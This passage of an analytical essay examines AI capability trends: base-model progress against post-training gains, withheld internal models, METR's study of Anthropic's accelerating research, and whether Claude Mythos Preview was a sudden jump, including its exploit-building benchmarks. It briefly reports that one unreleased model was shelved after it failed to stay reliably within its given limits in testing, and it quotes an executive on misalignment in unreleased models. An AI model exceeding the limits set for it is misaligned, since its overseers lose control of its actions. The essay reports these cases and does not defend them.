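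An average over all tokens can also hide a large gain in reasoning. Suppose one token in a thousand is the decisive step in an argument, and a new base model gives the right step a probability of 60% where the old one gave it 10%. Log-perplexity falls by only ln(6)/1000, or about 0.002, which is too little to see on a chart. Developers of recent models, including Olmo 3, have added worked reasoning to the last part of pretraining. OpenAI's later base models could therefore have been much better prepared for reasoning than GPT-4's while predicting code about equally well.

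Another weakness is the test text, which is a small amount of code from one company. A model can get better at predicting code because its developer put more code into the training mix. Pachocki calls code a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they had trained on. He reports the code results because OpenAI relies on them most in its own work. PYMNTS reports a more basic objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

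The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve, with its long flat stretch and sudden fall, comes from the way OpenAI measured it. The scale can mislead partly because it has an unknown floor, since even a perfect model couldn't predict some of the text. If the floor were 0.6, going from 0.91 to 0.89 would remove about 6% of the removable error. If it were 0.3, the same change would remove about 3%. Small changes on the flat stretch may therefore mean more than they seem to.

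Together, these problems mean we can't safely say that base models did not improve, but base models probably improved much less than the products did. The contrast with the ECI is large, and gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, that OpenAI's difficulties with pretraining in those years were basically common knowledge.

### Teaching and eliciting

Even a perfectly flat curve would show only that the later gains came after pretraining, not whether post-training revealed an ability or created it. People at leading companies describe this differently. Pachocki lists reinforcement learning among the ways to elicit what a model already has. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes that reinforcement learning "teaches" models to solve science problems and write code (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Raschka,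 whose view is close to Pachocki's, holds that pretraining gives a model its knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it.

None of the three presents this as an experimental result. Yue and colleagues found that base models given enough attempts caught up with their trained versions, which favours Pachocki's description, but their comparison covers small models and short training. Longer reinforcement learning on more kinds of problems could well add methods the base model never used. Log-perplexity would not reflect them, because it measures the base model, and Pachocki notes that step-by-step reasoning does not lower it even though it makes models far more capable.

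The 28 points are therefore closer to an upper limit on what was latent in GPT-4 than to an estimate of it. The September 2024 gain is the part most likely to have come from elicitation, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and developers had had little time to scale it up. Each later model had more of this training, so the word "latent" fits less and less well. An evaluator working with a few hundred examples would hardly call an ability hidden if it takes a very large training run to bring out.

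The gains may also be narrower than the index suggests. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, and benchmarks are full of such tasks because they can be scored automatically. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that this biases benchmarks towards clear-cut problems. It also argues, from records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, that models complete much shorter tasks in real research than forecasts based on benchmarks imply. The length of task that models could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts predicted.

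These records come from 2026, so they can't show how large the 2024 gain was in practical work. But they suggest that a jump in ECI doesn't reliably indicate a jump in usefulness. In late 2024, the change was probably bigger than the index shows for a mathematician with checkable problems, and smaller for a manager with vaguely defined projects.

### Mathematics in 2026

The mathematical results of 2026 came about in nearly the opposite way. OpenAI had tested its models on unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year. Pachocki writes that when it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, the model began to produce groundbreaking results. Former mathematicians on the staff saw answers to questions they had long thought about appear one after another in a single Slack thread. gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that the model was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model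 with the same pretraining, and that it also produced OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

In this case the base model improved before the surprise, unlike in 2024, when the surprise came without a much better base model. OpenAI had also been looking for this ability, using reasoning models and plenty of computing time, and its earlier models hadn't shown it, which is fair evidence that they didn't have it. The evidence would be stronger if the new model hadn't presumably differed from the old ones in its post-training as well.

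Steady improvement could still look sudden in mathematics because one wrong step spoils the whole answer, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued for arithmetic. In a proof of 50 steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 97% raises the success rate from about 0.5% to about 22%. So a sudden jump in scores need not mean that the way the model works changed suddenly.

The base model itself improved abruptly. After February 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.156 per year, roughly seven times as fast as before, according to Cotra and colleagues. Their calculation excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

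gw fills in a plausible history. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the technical problems were solved, OpenAI could apply the accumulated research and a large stock of computing power in quick succession. gw calls this the explanation to beat and thinks METR should have included it. If gw is right, this was an overhang too, but of unused research and chips. No existing model had the ability, so no amount of testing would have revealed it.

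A catch-up of this kind should slow down once OpenAI has used up its backlog, while a speed-up caused by AI doing the research might not. The 2026 data cover too short a period to distinguish the two.

The ECI shows no matching second break; as nostalgebraist points out, the pace of frontier progress did not double in 2024 and then double again. From 2023 to 2025 the index rose quickly while the base models barely improved. In 2026 the base models improved quickly, but the index kept rising at roughly the same rate. One possible reason is that the gains from reasoning training began to shrink just as the base models improved. Another is that the index, built from existing benchmarks, misses much of what it takes to solve an open problem.

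Either way, a forecaster needs both kinds of measurement, because someone who watched only log-perplexity would have missed the reasoning models, and the ECI barely indicated the mathematics. Even together, they don't show which abilities will come next. Kaplan says that loss, another name for log-perplexity, can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki expects further major abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, roughly five to six months from 0.76 at the pace of 2026. He does not know what they will be and thinks developers may not yet be testing for them.

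## Models that exist but have not been released

OpenAI has not released its mathematics model, so outsiders cannot prompt or fine-tune it. The company's staff know at least part of what the model can do and can use it in their work. The size of the gap between a developer's internal and public models depends on how long the developer waits to release them and how fast its models are improving.

### How a delay becomes a gap

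If every advance reaches the public after a delay of d years, the public sees today the ability that developers had d years ago:

S(t) = A(t − d)

If actual ability rises at a steady rate of r points a year, the gap is

G = r · d

With progress of 14 points a year, a six-month release delay hides 7 points. If progress speeds up to 28 points a year, the same delay hides 14, so the public can fall further behind even though developers release models as promptly as before. A one-year delay at the faster rate hides 28 points, which is equal to two years of progress at the original rate.

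A delay that keeps getting longer also changes the trend. If it grows by g months every month, released models improve at a rate of

r · (1 − g)

Suppose developers at first release every model immediately, and progress is 14 points a year. Progress then doubles to 28 points a year, and at the same time the delay before release starts to grow by half a month every month. Released models will keep improving by 14 points a year, so the public won't notice the change. If releases stop altogether, the delay grows by a month every month and progress seems to stop. When developers later catch up on their releases, the delay shrinks and progress looks faster than it is.

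Withholding a model hides how capable the best AI is only until some developer releases an equally capable one. If a developer never releases a model but sells an equally capable successor six months later, the public has waited six months for that level of ability. A rival's release can also end the wait, because anyone judging AI as a whole will look at the best model that any company has released.

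### Release delays before 2026

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the model's system card (a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks), and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. So when ChatGPT surprised the public in November 2022, OpenAI had already had a much stronger model for about three months.

Redwood Research estimates a delay of about ten months between OpenAI getting o1's training method to work and releasing the model. o1-preview came out in September 2024, so the method would have first worked around November 2023. Reuters reported that month on an OpenAI project called Q*, which could solve some school-level mathematics problems and which later reports linked to o1. The delays for GPT-4 and o1 aren't quite comparable, because OpenAI still had to scale up o1's training after the method worked. For much of those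 ten months, it may have had nothing as good as o1-preview to release.

In June 2024, about seven months into that period, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told an interviewer that the models in its labs were "not that far ahead of what the public has access to for free". The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* took this to mean that a big improvement was unlikely soon, and the AI critic Gary Marcus saw it as confirmation that progress had plateaued. OpenAI released o1-preview three months later. Murati may well have been right about the models that existed in June, but it was a mistake to treat her remark as a forecast, because a company can have a working method before it has a model that shows how well the method works.

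Her remark also fits an argument that competition had shortened delays since GPT-4. When OpenAI finished training GPT-4, no rival sold anything comparable, so it lost little by waiting. Once several companies had similar models, a developer lost customers to competitors each month it waited, and had less time to sell its model before a newer one made it obsolete. On this argument, the public should never be more than a few months behind. But the argument assumes that developers want to release their best models as soon as they can.

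### What developers held back in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its preparedness framework, its rules for dangerous abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "various degrees of misalignment" in the company's unreleased models, meaning that they did not always pursue the goals their developers intended. By early September, OpenAI had classified Astra as critical in cybersecurity but decided to release it broadly anyway. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first. The extra delay was therefore a matter of weeks for most kinds of work, but in hacking a gap remained after the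 release between what the model could do and what most users could access.

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given. Reuters (2026) reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relying on the Wall Street Journal. The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a planned release over safety, but it is weak evidence of how far unreleased models are ahead of released ones, since a version numbered 6.1 may have been only slightly more capable than Astra.

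Anthropic made a similar choice about a model it calls Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than the company's top Mythos model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in mid-August that Anthropic did not plan to release it. The company was not slowing development in general.

The broadest claim came in late November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, cites more than two dozen sources who see a widening gap between the power of AI and people's control over it. According to NDTV Profit's summary, the sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models that are significantly more capable than public ones. Some sources questioned whether the companies should ever release future leading models, or even keep training new ones.

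Mills does not name these sources, as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* points out. There were many of them, and people familiar with discussions inside the companies are in a good position to know what the models can do. However, alarmed employees are probably more willing than others to talk to a reporter, and "significantly exceed" could describe a lead of three months or two years. Neither company said how large the lead is when it replied. OpenAI told Axios that it had new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

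Delaying a model creates a hidden ability only if the delay comes after training. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen its security. A delay at that stage holds back the ability itself, so it leaves outsiders no further behind.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on the size and effect of this gap comes from a METR study, published on 5 November 2026, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. METR staff carried out the study from 12 August to 29 October, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report.

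METR had far more access to Anthropic than outsiders usually get. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it received, including benchmark scores for internal models, records of the computing power used in training, measures of how efficient the company's algorithms had become, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

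The study covered three recent unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR also lists an earlier model, from 2022, that Anthropic never released.

METR measured progress mainly with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

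When METR published, Model 2 had been finished for three to four months. That delay was shorter than GPT-4's, but progress was now 1.9 times as fast, so it corresponds to roughly six to eight months of progress at the earlier pace. Withholding was more serious in 2026 mainly because progress was faster and no release date was planned, rather than because of the length of the delay so far.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It attributed most of the current acceleration to the company's heavy use of AI in research, though other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. It found no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data.

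The self-reports from staff are much harder to interpret. Employees who used the most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that in February, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 typically made them twice as productive. Reported productivity therefore rose about sixfold, while the pace of progress increased far less. Some of this difference could be real, since a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. But the newest figures come partly from informal Slack polls, and Todd notes an earlier METR study in which programmers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them.

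The doubling applies only to tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can check. METR was less certain how far it extended to broader, vaguer work. The acceleration may be smaller than it looks because the AECI relies heavily on tasks with checkable results. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, and a company that starts behind can double its pace by catching up, even if the whole field does not. This would help explain why nostalgebraist saw Anthropic's slope roughly double in late 2025 while the trend of the best models from all companies hardly changed.

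METR also says it may have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates seemed to have risen further in recent months and growth on the AECI had sometimes understated the models' effect on real work. Most of the METR staff on the project settled on a figure of about two, but they still disagreed.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they relied on removed material, and they did rely on it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a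 roadmap for others to go faster". He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

METR accepts no payment for such assessments, although companies give it access to models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. This makes its judgment more credible than Anthropic's word alone. The public still cannot check the central evidence, and nobody has published a comparable study of OpenAI.

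Christiano argued that hidden ability slows real progress because people invest according to what they see. But when a company withholds a model, its own researchers can see the ability and use it every day. Withholding the model may reduce the company's sales and some outside investment, but the model can still help build its successor. Given the finding that AI drives much of the acceleration, actual ability can keep accelerating while the ability the public sees does not.

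### One step or a steeper trend

Thezvi argues that once Anthropic's internal models are on the chart, its progress can't be explained as one step up with Claude Mythos Preview, its strong model from spring 2026, and otherwise the old rate. According to thezvi, someone who looks only at public models can still argue for that explanation.

The table shows why the later models matter so much. It assumes an old rate of 14 points a year and shows how far above that trend a company's best model would be in two cases. In the first, the company gains an extra 6 points in a single step after six months, which is close to Mythos Preview's lead over Anthropic's earlier trend. In the second, the company's rate of progress doubles in October 2025.

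| Months after October 2025 | Single step | Doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 points | 7 points |
| 9 | 6 points | 10.5 points |
| 12 | 6 points | 14 points |

The two explanations' predictions differ by one point after six months, which is too little to tell them apart, and by 8 points after a year. Anthropic finished Models 2, 3 and 4 between July and October 2026, about nine to twelve months after the change, so these unreleased models could provide the best evidence for which explanation is right.

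The usual way of drawing trends makes this worse. By default, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* counts a model only if it beat every model released before it, as did earlier work by Epoch AI and METR. This method is sensible for tracking what the public can use, but it leaves out withheld models, however capable they are.

Adding the internal models did not change the estimate much, though. According to thezvi, the estimate in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which excluded the newest models, was about 1.7 times the old rate. The rise to 1.9 is small compared with METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the apparent acceleration was therefore already visible in the system card.

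The direction of the change is more informative than its size. In the example above, a single step makes progress over the first six months look 1.9 times as fast (13 points instead of 7). Over the full year, the ratio falls to 1.4 (20 points instead of 14) because the step happens only once. If progress has really sped up, the ratio stays high as newer models are added. The estimate for Anthropic rose slightly when METR included newer models, which is modest evidence against a single step.

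Inconsistent dates can also distort comparisons between withheld and public models. A developer might finish a model in July and release it in October. If an analyst dates withheld models by the end of training but public ones by their release, the withheld models will appear about three months too early relative to the public ones. If scores rise 14 points a year, that adds 3.5 points of apparent lead. A fair comparison uses the same kind of date for every model. It should also account for cost, since a company can run an expensive research model for its own staff that it would never sell to the public.

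Even well-informed outsiders seem to have expected less. thezvi reports that before the study, METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These forecasts may not refer to exactly the same quantity as the growth of the AECI, but they suggest that withholding models contributed to underestimation among people who follow the subject closely.

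### What outsiders can learn anyway

A developer can disclose a model without releasing it. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July and by mid-August had described it in a public risk report, so readers knew that a model stronger than Mythos existed. The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* notes that the same report showed Anthropic's models improving faster than a linear trend. Anthropic judged that progress had not yet reached twice its rate before AI assistance, a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous abilities.

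But outsiders who knew that Model 2 existed could still have underestimated how fast AI development was accelerating. METR also compared the August report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News. After reading her colleagues' study, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

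Outside evaluators reduce the gap for themselves and, to some extent, for everyone else. In a January 2025 post listed in its *Updates*, METR argued that models can be dangerous before public release. It then examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk report published in May 2026, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own risk staff's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval, with redactions limited to matters such as customer data and some details of model design. These terms are much better than those for METR's study of Anthropic's research, from which the company could remove any non-public information.

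The public often has to wait to learn what evaluators find. METR knew something about o1-preview, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in advance, but it published its evaluations on the days the companies released the models. Reviews can also be out of date when they appear. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR warns that its conclusions apply only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and so not to Mythos Preview, which already existed.

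Laws now require some disclosure as well. METR's guide for laboratory staff covers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the European Union's Code of Practice. SB 53 requires large developers to send California officials summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, so a government can know more than the public does. The summaries concern risk, though, and needn't include the benchmark scores a forecaster would want.

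Leaks reach the public, but the information is incomplete. The reports on Q* in 2023, on GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and on internal models in November 2026 all revealed that something existed or that staff were worried about it, but none gave outsiders a score they could plot.

Published results are better evidence of what a withheld model can do, because outsiders can examine them without using the model. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from its unreleased mathematics model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Readers can verify these proofs without trusting OpenAI, as long as the formal statement matches the original problem. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

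The most striking claim about a withheld model has much less evidence behind it so far. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, a mathematician at Anthropic has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the help of an unreleased Claude model. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, is one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Neither Yeni Şafak nor Business Today mentions any independent check of the proof. Until other mathematicians or a proof-checking program confirm it, it is a claim by the company that built the model. It is also unclear how much the mathematician contributed, since Business Today writes only that Claude "reportedly helped".

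Even correct proofs give a one-sided picture of a model's ability, because companies have more reason to publish successes than failures. Solving hundreds of problems is stronger evidence of ability if the model attempted a thousand than if it attempted a hundred thousand. Readers who hear only about the successes could therefore overestimate a withheld model, though they will underestimate what exists if they look only at released models.

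## Whether Claude Mythos Preview was a sudden jump

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a withheld model that seemed to arrive suddenly. The public first heard of it in March 2026 through a leak describing a new tier of Claude models, larger and more capable than Anthropic's Opus tier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, reports a "striking leap" in benchmark scores and says the model will not be offered for general use, largely because of its hacking ability. Anthropic instead gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, through a security programme called Project Glasswing.

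Nine days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and conceded that it was weaker than Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the public. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers when Fable 5's filters detect a request about hacking. Three days later Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page by the software vendor Bike4Mind. By 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described Fable 5 as the company's most capable general-access model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September and reports that they match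 or exceed Mythos 5 in hacking.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic measured the jump on the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It chose a date as a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to its best models before that date and another to those after it, and divided the slopes:

R = later slope / earlier slope

A ratio of 1 means the pace did not change. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

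These very different ratios describe the same jump. A later breakpoint leaves less time over which to spread it. If models improve by r points a year and one model arrives s points above the trend, T years after the breakpoint, then roughly

R = 1 + s / (rT)

Anthropic gave figures for r and s in its system card for Opus 4.7. A line through its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rises by about 13.6 points a year (r). Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line (s), and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 above it. The formula then gives a ratio of about 3.6 if the breakpoint is two months before Mythos Preview, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and 2.1 if it is four and a half months before, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. A single isolated step can therefore produce ratios like Anthropic's, so those ratios are little evidence that later models will keep improving faster.

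At 13.6 points a year, the 5.8-point step equals about five months of progress. Opus 4.7's single point equals less than a month and is within the margin of error.

The five months are uncertain too, because Anthropic had few tests hard enough for the model. On this kind of index, a model with ability θ should score about

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

on a test of difficulty d, where a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. If a is 1, raising ability from d to d + 1 raises the score from 50% to 73%. Raising it from d + 4 to d + 5 raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in the estimated ability. Most of Anthropic's tests were too easy for Mythos Preview in this way.

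Mythos 5's score was the first hint of whether the faster pace would last. The model scored 161.29 in June, while the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.91. That gain of 2.4 points in nine weeks is almost exactly what the old pace would produce. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 concludes that the old trend line had "simply shifted up". METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and called the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, though it could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability.

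This evidence was weak because a doubling of the old pace would have been hard to see. It would have produced a gain of 4.7 points, while the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 spans 8.1 points, from 157.3 to 165.4. METR's later study, which included three newer internal models, found that Anthropic's scores had grown nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

### A jump for one company or for the whole field

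Anthropic's chart shows only Claude models, so part of the jump could be Anthropic catching up with its rivals. To check this, the writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale. On that scale, Claude moved from behind its rivals to slightly ahead of them.

The conversion has weaknesses. Naam had a Claude model do it, and the resulting score for Claude 3 Opus did not match the public one. Mythos Preview also scored higher than every model that could have been used to fit the conversion, so its score on the public scale is an extrapolation.

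This kind of conversion also cannot remove Anthropic's own jump. Multiplying every AECI score by one constant and adding another changes both slopes by the same factor, so the ratio R stays the same. Naam's chart uses Anthropic's data to answer a different question, which is whether the best available AI sped up when Anthropic did.

Epoch AI had not yet released an official score for Mythos Preview, so *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, estimated one using Epoch AI's public code and the benchmark results in the system card. The estimated score was 160.35, about one month ahead of the trend for all developers, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing one flawed programming test and adding a few others raised the lead to two months, with a range of 0.3 to 4.5 months.

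The two scales have similar trends, at 13.6 and 14 points a year, though they are not directly comparable. If both estimates are about right, three or four months of Anthropic's five-month step came from catching up, and only one or two months put AI as a whole ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

The lead also varied a great deal from test to test:

| Test | What the model has to do | Mythos Preview's score | Lead over the trend |
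|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 93.9% | 10 months |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix faults in other, less widely copied software | 77.8% | 3 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without web search | Answer expert-level academic questions | 56.8% | 1.2 months |
| CyberGym | Reproduce known security flaws | 83.1% | None |

The ten-month lead is the least trustworthy. In February 2026, OpenAI found serious defects in about 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, such as tests that reject correct solutions. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 problems, so it must have solved at least 50 or so of the defective ones. It may have seen some of the solutions in training. Scores had also barely moved for almost a year, so any gain would look like many months of progress.

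SWE-bench Pro may have a similar problem. Anthropic had an AI judge estimate the probability that the model had memorised each solution. The median estimate was 42% for SWE-bench Pro and 35% for SWE-bench Verified, even though SWE-bench Pro uses software chosen to make memorisation less likely. Either the model had seen many of the solutions or the judge's estimates are unreliable. Without SWE-bench Pro, the model's overall score falls by 0.9 points, equivalent to nearly a month of progress.

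The choice of date matters about as much. *How good is Mythos?* dates every other model by its general release but Mythos Preview by its announcement. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on 9 June, when Fable 5 came out, its lead of one or two months over other models would have disappeared. The step on Anthropic's chart would have shrunk from five months to three.

### Hacking

Anthropic's strongest claims were about hacking, so a small lead in general ability does not refute them. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then build an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner did not intend.

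Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks test how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released within four weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

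*How good is Mythos?* reached a very different result, estimating that Mythos Preview was only 0.75 months ahead of the earlier trend and GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead. For each hacking test, the analysis fitted a trend to earlier record scores and resampled the data many times to estimate each new model's lead, then took the median across the tests. Even at the 90th percentile, Mythos Preview's lead was only 2.6 months.

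The lower estimate is poorly supported. It seems to rely on results for an early version of the model, which Epoch AI found to be very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. *How good is Mythos?* reports that no model had previously completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack that the UK's AI Security Institute uses as a test. According to Epoch AI, the April version completed it in three of ten attempts.

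CyberGym, which *How good is Mythos?* treats as the strongest evidence against a large jump, is also close to its ceiling. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. But about 5% of the tasks describe the flaw too vaguely, and Epoch AI suspects that many others don't make clear that only the described flaw counts. When any flaw counts, leading models succeed more than 95% of the time. Neither a test this close to its ceiling nor a median over several such tests can show a large lead.

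The seven-month lead Epoch AI found reflects a narrower set of skills than the name of the index suggests. Much of it comes from two new exploit-building benchmarks, the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, and Anthropic's own test on financial programs. Both exploit-building benchmarks use flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The result is therefore good evidence of a jump in building exploits but much weaker evidence about other kinds of hacking.

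Whether Mythos Preview was a sudden jump in finding flaws is a separate question. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing gave its partners up to $100 million in free use, so they may simply have searched much harder. The start-up AISLE claims that even small public models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

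So the many newly found flaws may partly reflect a capability gap that closed when somebody paid for a thorough search. AISLE's claim is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is usually easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview did raise fewer false alarms than older models and judge better which flaws were serious, which saves people a lot of checking.

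Building exploits looks much more like a new ability. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits for the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then gave several models the same tools and the same 50 kinds of crash to work from, and Mythos Preview did far better than the rest. Nearly all its successes used the same two bugs, so Anthropic repeated the test without those bugs. Mythos Preview still did best. Across the two tests it exploited four bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one.

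Removing the two bugs raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score. Anthropic thinks Sonnet had recognised the bugs as promising, failed to exploit them, and explored other options only once they were gone. The first test therefore understated Sonnet's ability, but not by enough to explain Mythos Preview's lead.

### What caused the step

Mythos Preview's announcement probably didn't reveal months of progress that Anthropic had kept secret. Anthropic's staff first got access to an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Six weeks of progress at the old pace would add 1.6 points, out of a step of 5.8. The true contribution is smaller, because earlier Claude models had also spent time in internal use before release. A delay would explain the whole step only if Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back for five months longer than its predecessors. Anthropic has not published the date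 when pretraining ended, but it reviewed the first early version for 24 hours before giving it to staff, which doesn't suggest a long wait.

The early version of the model was about level with GPT-5.5 in hacking, but the April version was well ahead. A good part of that lead probably came from late training, shortly before the announcement, and so wasn't hidden for long.

A larger model is a more plausible cause. The leak described a new, larger tier, and Mythos Preview costs four to five times as much per token as GPT-5.5, although a high price can have other causes. The best evidence is that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 stayed on the old trend line. A research advance that improved every model should have improved them too, unless it came too late for their training. A larger tier would raise Anthropic's best score once, and progress could then continue at the old pace from a higher level. Anthropic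 reported this pattern in June.

Anthropic credits human research. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that the advances it could identify had come without much help from AI. Anthropic says this is its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive. Ryan Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining. That fits both explanations, since better research may have made a larger model worth training.

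AI assistance may matter more for the models that came afterwards. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic thought that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times as much, or about 40-fold productivity, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Greenblatt estimated that fourfold productivity would already make progress about 1.75 times as fast. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity,

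pace = u^ε

where u is the productivity multiplier, then Anthropic's estimate implies that ε is about 0.19 and that fourfold productivity speeds up progress by only 1.3 times. Greenblatt's implies an ε of about 0.4, so less than sixfold productivity would be enough to double the pace. Neither figure explains the step itself, because the people who built Mythos Preview had only weaker models to help them.

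### What forecasters expected

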